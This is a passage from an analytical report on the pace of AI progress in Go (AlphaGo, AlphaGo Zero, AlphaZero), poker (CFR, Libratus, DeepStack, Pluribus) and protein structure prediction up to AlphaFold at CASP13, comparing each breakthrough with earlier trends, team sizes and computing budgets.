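The two sides use different baselines. People who say AlphaGo came a decade early compare it, with its large team and cluster, with what experts expected from the existing small teams. Brundage compares it with what a team and cluster of that size should have achieved, and he proposes keeping separate records for small and large projects. He allows that AlphaGo may have come a few years ahead of the reported trend, but he thinks that is about what one should expect when a company suddenly puts far more people and machines on a problem.

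His explanation about people holds up best. AlphaGo's parts all built on known methods, but someone had to train three networks, discover that the value network needed 30 million separate games, and make a slow neural network work inside a fast search. A hobbyist would have found this hard to do in a year. The figure of a decade, by contrast, rests on one programmer's judgement, and Yamashita's extrapolation and Bowling's estimate were both much closer.

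Huang announced the paper on the computer-go mailing list, where someone signing as Hideki replied with praise for the "interesting idea to train the value network and surprising power of the cloud".

Brundage adds that the size of a jump can depend on when someone first makes a serious attempt. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, faster machines might have taken it from amateur to superhuman play in one step. Ten or twenty years earlier, the same algorithms would probably have fallen short. On this view, hardware keeps improving while a problem is neglected, and the first well-funded project benefits from all of that improvement at once.

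He also tested the argument with a forecast. Extending the hardware trend from two seconds per move to about five minutes, he estimated that the October program would reach roughly 3,500 points, Lee Sedol's level. The arithmetic is plausible, since the extra time amounts to about seven doublings, which at 54 points each would add some 390 points to 3,168. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had improved the program before the match, so the result didn't cleanly test the forecast. AlphaGo Lee later scored 3,739 at only five seconds per move, so the team had improved the program by about 600 points in the five months after it beat Fan Hui.

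### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. It started with random moves and received only the positions of the stones as input. Earlier versions also received hand-designed features, such as whether a move would work in a ladder, a chasing sequence that can cross the whole board. AlphaGo Zero used no playouts, and a single network gave both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win.

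The main change was to put the search inside the training loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. The current network guides the search.
2. It records how the search divided its simulations among the moves in each position, and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the result.
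4. The improved network guides the next round of games.

This works because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first impression. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.10 but the search devotes 640 of its 1,600 simulations to it, training pushes the probability towards 0.40. The next search starts from that better guess and can look further ahead. For each position, training reduces the quantity

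(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* the network's estimate of it, *π* the search's preference for each move and *p* the network's probability for that move. The last term penalises large values of the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, to discourage memorising.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the match in Seoul and won 100–0, using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. That version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

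| Program | Learned from human games | Chips during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | Not given | 3,055 |

The highest ratings come from games between closely related programs, so the differences are probably inflated. The order is not in doubt.

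Zero's success showed that AlphaGo could reach this level without human games, a question Brundage had left open. To measure the value of human games, Silver and colleagues trained the same type of network to predict moves in games from KGS. This network played better at first and was always better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Zero learned ladders only late in its training, although people learn them early.

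Human games were thus a shortcut that DeepMind no longer needed. But the design of the network contributed more to Zero's strength than the absence of human games did. Master, which used the same algorithm and network design but also had human games and hand-designed features, was only 327 points weaker. When DeepMind trained different networks on the same set of games, it found that residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the next layers, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Image recognition researchers had introduced residual networks, so DeepMind was again applying a published idea to Go.

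The large cluster that AlphaGo Fan used during play made up for weaker networks. AlphaGo Zero's network, choosing moves without any search, rated almost as high as AlphaGo Fan had with 176 GPUs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, show the rated power of the chips used during play falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

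AlphaGo Zero could run on one machine, but it was very expensive to train. OpenAI estimated that its training took about 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's. By OpenAI's figures for AlexNet, that is roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. The three training stages of AlphaGo Fan took about 1,450 GPU-days, or between 2 and 5 petaflop/s-days under OpenAI's assumptions about the GPUs of that period. These figures suggest that Zero's training took several hundred times as much computation, but the true ratio is smaller because the AlphaGo Fan figure excludes the machines that generated the 30 million games for its value network. Other groups later repeated Zero's method with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo.

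### AlphaZero

DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero. *Learning to Play* describes it as the same combination of tree search and a 20-block residual network that had learned Go. DeepMind published the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its fuller account, Silver (2018), compares AlphaZero with the chess program Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo and earlier versions of AlphaGo. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps in each game, as many as AlphaGo Zero did in its three-day run.

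*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that all previous strong programs in chess and shogi had used alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, together with evaluation rules specific to the game. AlphaZero beat them with evaluation rules it had learned for itself. The method carried over from game to game, but each game still needed its own training, because a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

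Chess shows more clearly than Go that a problem can attract a great deal of work and still be neglected, in the sense that nobody has properly tried the newest approach. Programmers had worked on chess for decades, and their programs' ratings had risen steadily. But the strongest programs all used one family of methods, and a method developed for Go overtook them.

### The five facts for Go

1. Programs gained about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013 and 1.4 a year between 2008 and 2012. After March 2012 they took nearly four years to gain one more rank.
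2. Before AlphaGo, the strongest programs came from individuals, pairs and small university groups. Coulom worked on Crazy Stone for seven years. The leading programs usually ran on a few dozen processor cores.
3. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. Training the networks for the match with Fan Hui took about 1,450 GPU-days, plus the generation of the self-play games. During play, the program used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.
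4. Monte Carlo tree search, networks for predicting moves and the combination of the two were all in print by December 2014. A value network that could judge full-board positions was not.
5. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 1,211 Elo points on the cluster, 809 on a machine with two GPUs and 252 with one. The gain was probably three to five dan ranks. That means a jump of 8 to 17 years measured against the plateau, and of less than two years measured against the long-run trend. Nobody has estimated how much a team of 20 would have gained with the older methods, so the part of the jump that more people alone would have produced remains unknown.

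## Poker, 2005–2019: progress led by university groups

Poker programs overtook professional players at about the same time as AlphaGo did in Go. The main results came from groups at the University of Alberta and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) that had worked on poker for ten years or more, rather than from a large laboratory that took up the problem late. Facebook joined only for the last of these results, the six-player program Pluribus.

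All the programs play Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. Players can bet, match a bet, or fold, which means giving up the hand and the money they have already put in the pot. In limit hold'em every bet has a fixed size. In no-limit hold'em players may bet anything up to all their chips, which makes the game much larger. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts two-player limit hold'em at about 10^14 decision points and the no-limit game at more than 10^160, close to its figure of 10^170 for Go.

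Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed bet, the big blind, and the other must put in half as much. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The players swap blinds after each hand, so one who always folds loses 750 mbb on average. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizeable.

### Why hidden cards defeat the methods used in Go

AlphaGo can stop its search at any position and use the value network's estimate of who will win, because the value of a Go position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In poker, the value of a situation also depends on what each player can infer about the other's cards, and therefore on how both would have played other hands.

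*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly before the second does. Suppose a program moves first, looks one move ahead, and assumes that its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the program may as well play rock every time. But an opponent who notices can switch to paper and win every round, because the value of zero was correct only while the program kept varying its choice.

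Bluffing raises the same difficulty. If a player bets heavily only with the best hands, opponents will fold. The player must sometimes make the same bet with a weak hand, and the value of the bluff depends on how often the player does this.

Poker researchers try to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With seats alternating, a strategy's exploitability is its average loss per hand against the opponent best able to beat it.

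### Counterfactual regret minimization

In 2007 researchers at Alberta published counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play that approaches an equilibrium. It repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a hand against itself. Its choices are random at first.
2. At each decision, it calculates what every available action would have earned and subtracts the average for its current mix of actions. The difference is the regret for that action.
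3. It adds each regret to a running total for the action.
4. It chooses future actions in proportion to their positive totals.

The last step, regret matching, gives action *a* the probability

*p*(*a*) = *R*⁺(*a*) / Σ *R*⁺(*b*)

where *R*⁺ is the running total, or zero if the total is negative, and the sum covers all available actions *b*. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

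Take ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The table lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Program's probabilities | Opponent's move | Regrets from this round | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | | | |

In round 1, the program's mix earns zero on average against paper, so each move's regret equals its payoff. Only scissors has a positive total, so the program plays scissors in round 2 and loses to rock. Paper would have earned 1 instead of −1, which adds 2 to paper's total, so the program plays paper with probability two thirds in round 3.

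These probabilities can keep swinging back and forth. But if both sides learn this way, their average strategy over all rounds approaches the equilibrium of one third each.

A poker player makes many decisions in a row and cannot distinguish between situations that differ only in the opponent's private cards. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) keeps one set of regret totals for all such situations, and weights each regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead there. It is called "counterfactual" because the weighting assumes the player did everything necessary to reach that point. Its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of decision points, which made much larger games feasible.

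### The size of games that programs could solve

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) traces the growth in the size of solved poker games, measured in decision points after removing equivalent arrangements of the cards. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm of CMU used an older method to solve a simplified game with 3.9 million decision points. By 2012 researchers had used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to solve a game with 38 billion. In January 2015 the Alberta group announced Cepheus, a program that essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, which has 13.8 trillion decision points.

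Between 2005 and 2012, the largest solved game grew tenfold about every 21 months. Cepheus then solved a game 363 times larger, which equals 4.5 years of progress at that rate. Two to three years had passed, so Cepheus was only about two years ahead of that trend. Seventeen years before Cepheus, Koller and Pfeffer had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker.

Cepheus used CFR+, which *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each round, so an action that did badly early on can quickly come back into play. In the example above, rock would enter round 2 with a total of 0 instead of −1, and the probabilities in round 3 would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Oskari Tammelin, who proposed the method, had no university post. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and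 colleagues), the original announcement, lists him as unaffiliated.

The claim to have solved the game rests on a calculation of Cepheus's worst-case loss. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years gets through 61 million hands. Luck would still leave an uncertainty of about 1 mbb (a thousandth of a big blind) per hand in that player's results, so nobody could distinguish a strategy with a smaller worst-case loss from a perfect one in a lifetime of play. Kan, a former member of the group, writes in the blog post *UofA CPRG Solves Heads-Up Fixed Limit Hold'em* that Cepheus met this standard after 900 CPU-years of computation.

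### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

Five teams entered the first competition in 2006, according to Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*. The University of Alberta's team had 11 members. Its program won every match, beating its closest rival by 50 to 110 mbb and CMU's program by 180, according to the university's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006). Dozens of research groups and hobbyists took up limit hold'em in the following years.

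CMU later caught up. Its programs won the no-limit event in 2014 and 2016, and in 2016 Baby Tartanian8 came first in both categories, as Spice and Froelich report in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*. It beat the next two programs by only 12 and 24 mbb, and progress in the competition looked gradual.

But the competition only compared programs with one another, and the programs shared a serious weakness. No computer could run CFR on 10^160 decision points, so programmers solved an abstraction, a smaller game that treats similar hands and similar bets as identical. A program trained on bets of $100 and $200 had to round a bet of $150 to one of them. Moravčík and colleagues tested three leading programs from 2014 and 2016 with a method for finding weaknesses in a strategy. The method won at least 3,300 mbb per hand from each, more than four times what a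 program would lose by folding every hand.

### Claudico, the baseline

In spring 2015, CMU's Claudico played 80,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against four of the world's best two-player specialists. Sandholm had built it with graduate students Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried on a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *LIFE is NOT Chess*. The professionals finished $732,713 ahead in play money. The big blind was $100, according to The Robot Report, so they won by 92 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

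CMU's press release, Spice and Watts (2015), *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, called the result a statistical tie. Moravčík and colleagues quote a poker website that called it a "huge margin of victory". Both descriptions are defensible, because 92 mbb is a large margin between professionals and the uncertainty, even after 80,000 hands, is about the same size.

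Less than two years later, programs from both universities beat professionals at the same game.

| Program and match | Human opponents | Hands | Program's result, mbb per hand | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 specialists | 80,000 | −92 | About ±100 |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +486 | ±40 |
| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | +147 | About ±80 |
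| Pluribus, one copy against five people | 13 professionals in turn | 10,000 | +48 | ±49 |
| Pluribus, five copies against one person | 2 professionals | 10,000 | +32 | ±29 |

The margin of error for Libratus is calculated from its published p-value of 0.0002. The margin for Claudico assumes that luck affected its 2015 match as much as it affected the Libratus match. The margins for Pluribus are about twice the published standard errors. Cepheus is not included because its main result was a bound on how much it could lose.

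### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Both successful two-player programs calculated a new strategy during the hand. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a given sequence of bets and shared cards. It is much smaller than the whole game, so a program can treat hands and bets in finer detail. Solving a subgame is difficult because its best strategy can depend on other subgames that the players never reach, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*.

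Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, the blueprint. From the third betting round on, it solves the rest of the hand again in this way:

1. It takes from the blueprint an estimate of what each possible hand is worth to the opponent.
2. It sets up an imaginary game in which the opponent gets a random hand and can either accept that amount or play on.
3. It solves this game with CFR+ and uses the resulting strategy.
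4. When the opponent bets again, it repeats the calculation with the exact size of the bet.

Suppose a pair of kings is worth three big blinds to the opponent under the blueprint. If a new strategy let kings earn four, an opponent in the imaginary game would always play on with them, and the solver would have to change the strategy. The opponent therefore gains little or nothing by departing from the blueprint. Earlier programs had assumed that the opponent would follow it.

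Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), tested both approaches on small versions of poker where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In one version, the blueprint alone could lose 41 mbb per hand. The older, unsafe method raised this to 397, while the safe method cut it to 10. In another test, exploitability was 1,465 when the program rounded an unfamiliar bet and 119 when it solved again after the bet.

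Libratus still relied on its blueprint in the first two betting rounds. Each night during the match, it calculated responses to bet sizes that its opponents had often used and that the blueprint had handled only by rounding.

DeepStack, from Alberta and two universities in Prague, recalculates its strategy at every decision instead of following a blueprint. Between decisions it keeps only two lists: the probability that it would have reached this point with each possible hand, and what the opponent could expect to earn with each of theirs. To avoid calculating to the end of the hand, in the first two rounds it stops at the end of the current round and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond. The networks take the probabilities of both players' hands as input, along with the pot and the shared cards, so their estimates change when the strategies change. A value network of the kind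 used in Go, by contrast, takes only the position as input.

DeepStack trained its main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations and their approximate solutions. It looked ahead only a short way and considered only a few bet sizes, which reduced each calculation to about 10 million decision points. One gaming graphics card could solve this in under five seconds. The method that had found large weaknesses in the competition programs found none in DeepStack and lost at least 350 mbb per hand against it.

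### How strong the opponents were

DeepStack's win rate is more than three times that of Libratus, but the two programs faced very different opponents. Brown and Sandholm, whose program was a direct rival, object that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. The results support this objection, since two of the 11 players who completed their 3,000 hands lost about 1,000 mbb per hand, more than if they had folded every time. Only the top three players received prizes, so players who fell behind had little reason to keep trying. The best performer lost an estimated 70 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 119, so it is not clear that DeepStack was better than that player.

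DeepStack's margin of error is small because its team used AIVAT, a technique that estimates how much luck contributed to each result and subtracts that amount. Without AIVAT, the margin would have been 220 mbb.

Libratus played four leading specialists, who split $200,000 in prize money mostly according to how well they did. Two of them, Dong Kim and Jason Les, had also played Claudico. Libratus's win of 147 mbb per hand is the stronger evidence of superhuman play. It was an improvement of 239 ± 125 mbb per hand over Claudico's loss about 20 months earlier. Even the low end of that range is more than twice what professionals consider a sizeable lead.

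### Why Pluribus was so cheap

Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that their program used about 25 million core-hours on a supercomputer. About 6 million went into the blueprint, 3 million into solving subgames and 3 million into the nightly improvements. The other 13 million went into experiments and evaluation. During play, Libratus used 50 of the supercomputer's nodes for each game.

Pluribus computed its blueprint for six-player poker in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours. Brown and Sandholm estimate that this would have cost $144 on rented machines. During play, Pluribus needed two processors, whereas AlphaGo had used 48 TPUs against Lee Sedol. The $144 does not include experiments, so it is fair to compare only the blueprint costs of Pluribus and Libratus, and Pluribus's was almost 500 times cheaper.

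Most of the saving came from a better way to stop the search early. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus needed a very detailed blueprint for the first two rounds because it always solved subgames to the end of the hand, which took too much computation that early. Pluribus stops sooner and assumes that each player may then follow either the blueprint or one of three variants of it, which fold, call or raise more often. If Pluribus chose an unbalanced strategy, an opponent could exploit it by switching to one of these continuations, much as a player can switch to paper against someone who always chooses rock. Pluribus can therefore search from the second round on and needs a detailed blueprint only for the first.

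It also computed the blueprint more efficiently by giving less weight to the earliest rounds of self-play, when its moves were nearly random, and by mostly skipping actions that had done very badly.

The evidence that Pluribus is superhuman is weaker than for Libratus. Its lead over tables of five professionals was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.028), and a normal 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. In the other experiment, its combined lead over Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson was clearer, but its lead over Elias alone was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.033), and its lead over Ferguson alone was not significant even on that test. The theoretical support is also weaker, because an equilibrium strategy does not protect a player against losses when there are more than two players.

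Facebook played a small part in Pluribus. Brown worked at its AI laboratory while finishing his doctorate at CMU, and the company paid the professional players. But most of the code came from Sandholm's laboratory, and public grants supported the research. Facebook describes Pluribus as a series of innovations on Libratus.

### Money and ideas

| Program | Authors of the main paper | Computing to prepare the strategy, in core-years | Hardware during play |
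|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | 4 | 900 | Stored strategy of 11 terabytes |
| DeepStack | 10 | 175, plus half a GPU-year | 1 GPU |
| Libratus | 2 | 680 for the blueprint | 50 supercomputer nodes |
| Pluribus | 2 | 1.4 | 2 CPUs |

The clearest test of whether more computation or new methods mattered more comes from matches between Libratus and Baby Tartanian8, CMU's champion of 2016. Playing only from its blueprint, which had taken 6 million core-hours to compute, Libratus lost by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand. When it also solved subgames during play, it won by 63 ± 28 mbb per hand. A very large calculation with the old approach had produced no measurable gain over the previous champion. The new approach also needed a supercomputer at first, but within two and a half years better algorithms had eliminated most of that computation.

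Safe methods for solving subgames had also been in print since 2014, but they performed worse in matches than unsafe ones, so nobody used them in competition. Alberta and CMU then independently found ways to make them perform well, and their programs beat professionals within about two months of each other. If either group had given up, the result would probably have come only slightly later.

The universities had plenty of computing power, though, because public supercomputing centres provided the machines. At the price used for the $144 estimate, Libratus's core-hours would have cost about $290,000, far more than a hobbyist could pay. Poker research therefore lacked the combination of tiny teams and modest hardware that DeepMind found in Go, and a large company would have gained less by simply adding resources. It is impossible to tell whether such a company could have beaten the professionals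 several years earlier, because none tried.

### The five facts for poker

1. The largest solved game grew tenfold about every 21 months between 2005 and 2012. For no-limit play against top specialists, the baseline is one match, which Claudico lost by 92 mbb per hand in 2015.
2. Alberta had 11 people on its 2006 team, and dozens of groups and hobbyists later worked on the problem. The leading groups used supercomputers.
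3. No newcomer took over. DeepStack had ten authors and Libratus two. Preparing their strategies took about 175 and 680 core-years, and during play they used one GPU and 50 supercomputer nodes.
4. CFR had been in print since 2007 and safe subgame solving since 2014. The refinements that made subgame solving strong enough for matches were new.
5. Cepheus was about two years ahead of the trend in solved games. Libratus did 239 mbb per hand better than Claudico, but one earlier match gives no rate with which to convert this into years. Nor do the records of people and computing before 2015 allow an adjustment for effort.

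## Protein structure prediction up to CASP13, 1994–2018

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein can do. Reading the order of the residues is fairly easy, but finding the shape takes an experiment, such as scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein. In structure prediction, researchers try to compute the shape from the order of the residues.

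When DeepMind took up protein structure prediction, far more people were working on it than had ever worked on Go programs. DeepMind's program AlphaFold still came first on the hardest proteins in the 2018 round of CASP. But the field had started making progress again about four years earlier, and several academic groups also improved in 2018.

### The blind contest

CASP tests predictions on proteins whose shapes nobody has published yet. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, describe how the 2016 round worked:

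1. Laboratories that were about to solve a structure told the organisers, who released the protein's sequence as a target.
2. Research groups submitted up to five models of each target and marked the one they trusted most. Automatic servers had three days, and groups that also used human judgement usually had up to three weeks.
3. Independent assessors compared the models with the experimental structures without knowing who had made them.

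Predictors therefore cannot adjust a program until it fits the answer, and assessors cannot favour a famous laboratory. In 2018, 98 groups from 21 countries entered the thirteenth round, CASP13 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). The assessors divided 80 proteins into 111 parts and scored each separately.

A target is much easier to predict if someone has already solved the structure of a related protein, because predictors can use that structure as a template and adapt it. If a sequence search finds no template, the protein is a free-modelling target. CASP13 had 31 of these, and some other targets fell between free modelling and template-based modelling.

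### How GDT_TS works

To score a model, the assessors lay it over the real structure and measure how far the central carbon atom of each residue is from its true position. They use four cut-offs: 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms, where an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 angstrom of their true positions, and so on.

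Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a model places 60 of them within 1 angstrom, 100 within 2, 140 within 4 and 180 within 8. The percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, so the model's GDT_TS score is their average, 60. A model that places half the protein perfectly and the other half more than 8 angstroms away scores 50. GDT_TS gives credit for the correct half, whereas the older measure, based on an average of squared errors, could make the same model look worthless. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* names this as an advantage of GDT_TS.

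A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. As a rule of thumb, Kryshtafovych and colleagues take a score above about 50 to mean the overall fold is right, and one above about 75 to mean many of the atomic details are right too.

### The plateau and its end

Scores rose quickly in the first rounds of CASP, though from a very low start. Between 1998 and 2002, the gains came mainly from better search tools, which found increasingly distant relatives of the target protein to serve as templates. Researchers also tried to build the physics of folding into their methods, which worked for some small proteins but not for larger ones.

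Progress on free-modelling targets then stalled. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher who entered CASP13 with his own program, wrote shortly afterwards in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the free-modelling curve had been basically flat for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. CASP's own summary of its results is slightly more favourable, reporting sustained progress since 2000, but mainly on proteins of 120 residues or fewer.

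The word "plateau" describes template-based modelling less well. In *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments*, Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult (2013) found that models were substantially better than ten years earlier, especially in regions that predictors could not easily copy from one template. But progress was slow. By CASP's account, accuracy improved twice as much between 2014 and 2018 as between 2004 and 2014, or five times the average yearly rate.

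Some of the slow improvement also came from more data. Experiments add solved structures to the public archive each year, so a predictor will find better templates even if its methods don't change. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award* concludes that, after correcting for the larger database, results had largely plateaued by 2014.

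Free modelling began to recover at CASP11 in 2014. David Baker's laboratory accurately predicted a structure without a template, and the contest received its first good model of a new fold as long as 256 residues. At CASP12 in 2016, half of the 32 targets with more than 100 residues had a model that scored above 50. Predictors had almost never reached that score on proteins of this size before.

### Inferring contacts from evolution

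The recovery came from a way of working out which residues touch each other in the folded protein. It uses the sequences of related proteins from many species, which have changed over time but kept roughly the same shape:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one protein in each row and matching positions in the same column. This is a multiple sequence alignment.
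2. It looks for pairs of columns that change together. If a mutation disturbs the fit between two touching residues, a mutation in the partner can restore it.
3. It separates direct links from indirect ones. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, although they may be far apart.
4. It lists the pairs most likely to be in contact, which usually means within 8 angstroms, and a folding program looks for a shape that brings those pairs together.

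Suppose an alignment contains 1,000 proteins. At position 12, half of them have a large residue and half have a small one, and the same is true at position 80. If the two positions varied independently, about 250 proteins would have large residues at both. If only 20 do, another 20 have small residues at both, and the other 960 have one of each, the two positions are probably close together in the folded protein. Two large residues would not fit into the space there, and two small ones would leave a gap.

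Researchers had tried to predict contacts from such patterns since the early 1990s, but for many years only about a fifth of their most confident predictions were right. They compared one pair of positions at a time, so they could not tell direct links from indirect ones. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), a peer-reviewed version of his post, dates the statistical basis for a better method to 1999. Its inventors could test it only in simulation, because no one had yet sequenced enough related proteins. Several academic groups made it work on real proteins between 2009 and 2013.

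Even then, the method needed several hundred suitable sequences for each target. The newest programs that used it did not enter CASP10. *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10* suggests this was because none of the 114 targets had a deep enough alignment. Gene sequencing projects later supplied more data, and by 2016 most groups had adopted the method.

CASP measures contact prediction by taking the most confident predictions, one for every five residues in the protein, and counting how many are right. Only pairs at least 24 positions apart along the chain count, since close neighbours are easy to guess. For a protein of 200 residues, this means 40 predictions:

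| Contest | Precision of the best group | Correct predictions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds | About 20 percent | 8 |
| CASP11, 2014 | 27 percent | 11 |
| CASP12, 2016 | 47 percent | 19 |
| CASP13, 2018 | 70 percent | 28 |

The rise in 2016 was almost as large as the one in 2018, and it came from more than one group. At CASP12, 26 methods outperformed the best method from two years earlier.

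### Neural networks before AlphaFold

A contact map is a square grid with a row and a column for every residue and a mark wherever two residues touch. It resembles an image, so networks developed for image recognition can learn to predict it. Researchers train them on proteins with known structures, using the alignment and the links between its columns as input and the true contact map as the target output.

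Jinbo Xu's group published the first major version of this approach in 2017. It used a deep residual network, the type AlphaGo Zero used for Go that year. The network processed the whole grid at once, so its prediction for one doubtful pair could draw on the pattern of the others. At CASP12 it predicted contacts very well, but Xu's group had not yet fully connected it to a program for building structures. The group that predicted the best structures there made little use of deep learning.

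A few weeks before the CASP13 results came out, Xu posted a paper on a new version of his program RaptorX, which predicted distances instead of contacts. A contact map records only whether two residues are within 8 angstroms of each other. RaptorX might give a 10 percent probability that they are between 4 and 4.5 angstroms apart, and similar probabilities for other ranges. It used these probabilities to calculate upper and lower limits for each distance, which it passed to an existing folding program. According to AlQuraishi's post, some people in the field expected Xu to win.

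### How the first AlphaFold folded a protein

DeepMind had also decided to predict distances, apparently independently of Xu. AlphaFold started from a multiple sequence alignment, as its rivals did. Its network was hundreds of layers deep and predicted a probability distribution for the distance between each pair of residues.

Xu's program reduced each set of probabilities to two limits, but AlphaFold kept all of them. It turned them into a potential, a number that is low when a fold agrees with the predicted distances and high when it does not. In its standard form, such a potential is

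*E* = −Σ ln ( *p*(*d*) / *r*(*d*) )

where the sum covers all pairs of residues and *d* is the distance between two of them in the fold under test. The network gives that distance the probability *p*. The reference probability *r* is what one would expect without knowing the particular protein, and it keeps the program from favouring a distance only because it is common everywhere. Earlier researchers had designed such references by hand, whereas AlphaFold learned its own.

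Suppose the network gives a pair of residues a probability of 0.30 of being about 6 angstroms apart and 0.01 of being about 12 apart, and the reference probability is 0.05 at both distances. The pair contributes −ln 6 = −1.8 to the total at 6 angstroms and −ln 0.2 = 1.6 at 12. Moving the two residues from 12 to 6 angstroms apart therefore lowers the total by 3.4, unless it makes the distances of other pairs less probable, and a protein of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs.

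AlphaFold smoothed the potential into a continuous function and added terms from Rosetta, an established protein-modelling program, to account for physical forces. It then folded the chain by gradient descent. It calculated how a small change in each part of the chain would affect the sum of the potential and the added terms, shifted the whole chain in the direction that lowered this sum, and repeated the process until the sum stopped falling.

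This was much simpler than the usual approach, in which a complicated program tries many possible folds. DeepMind had also begun with a more complicated method, which assembled the protein from fragments. The team discovered only halfway through CASP13 that gradient descent alone worked well enough. AlQuraishi thinks that the field was so used to feeding contacts into complex folding programs that few people could see the programs as unnecessary.

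The potential is specific to one family of proteins, because it depends entirely on the alignment. AlphaFold could predict little about a protein with few known relatives, and it did poorly on at least one such target at CASP13. It also could not reliably predict how a single mutation would change a protein's shape.

### The results of CASP13

AlphaFold won the free-modelling category, ahead of Yang Zhang's group by a margin that AlQuraishi describes as unusually large by CASP standards. Zhang's group won the template-based category and was not far behind AlphaFold on all targets together.

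The average score of the best free-modelling models rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. These averages use the best model any group submitted for each target, so AlphaFold's own average cannot have been higher than 65.7. Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked whether easier targets could explain the rise and found that average difficulty had changed very little over the last three rounds.

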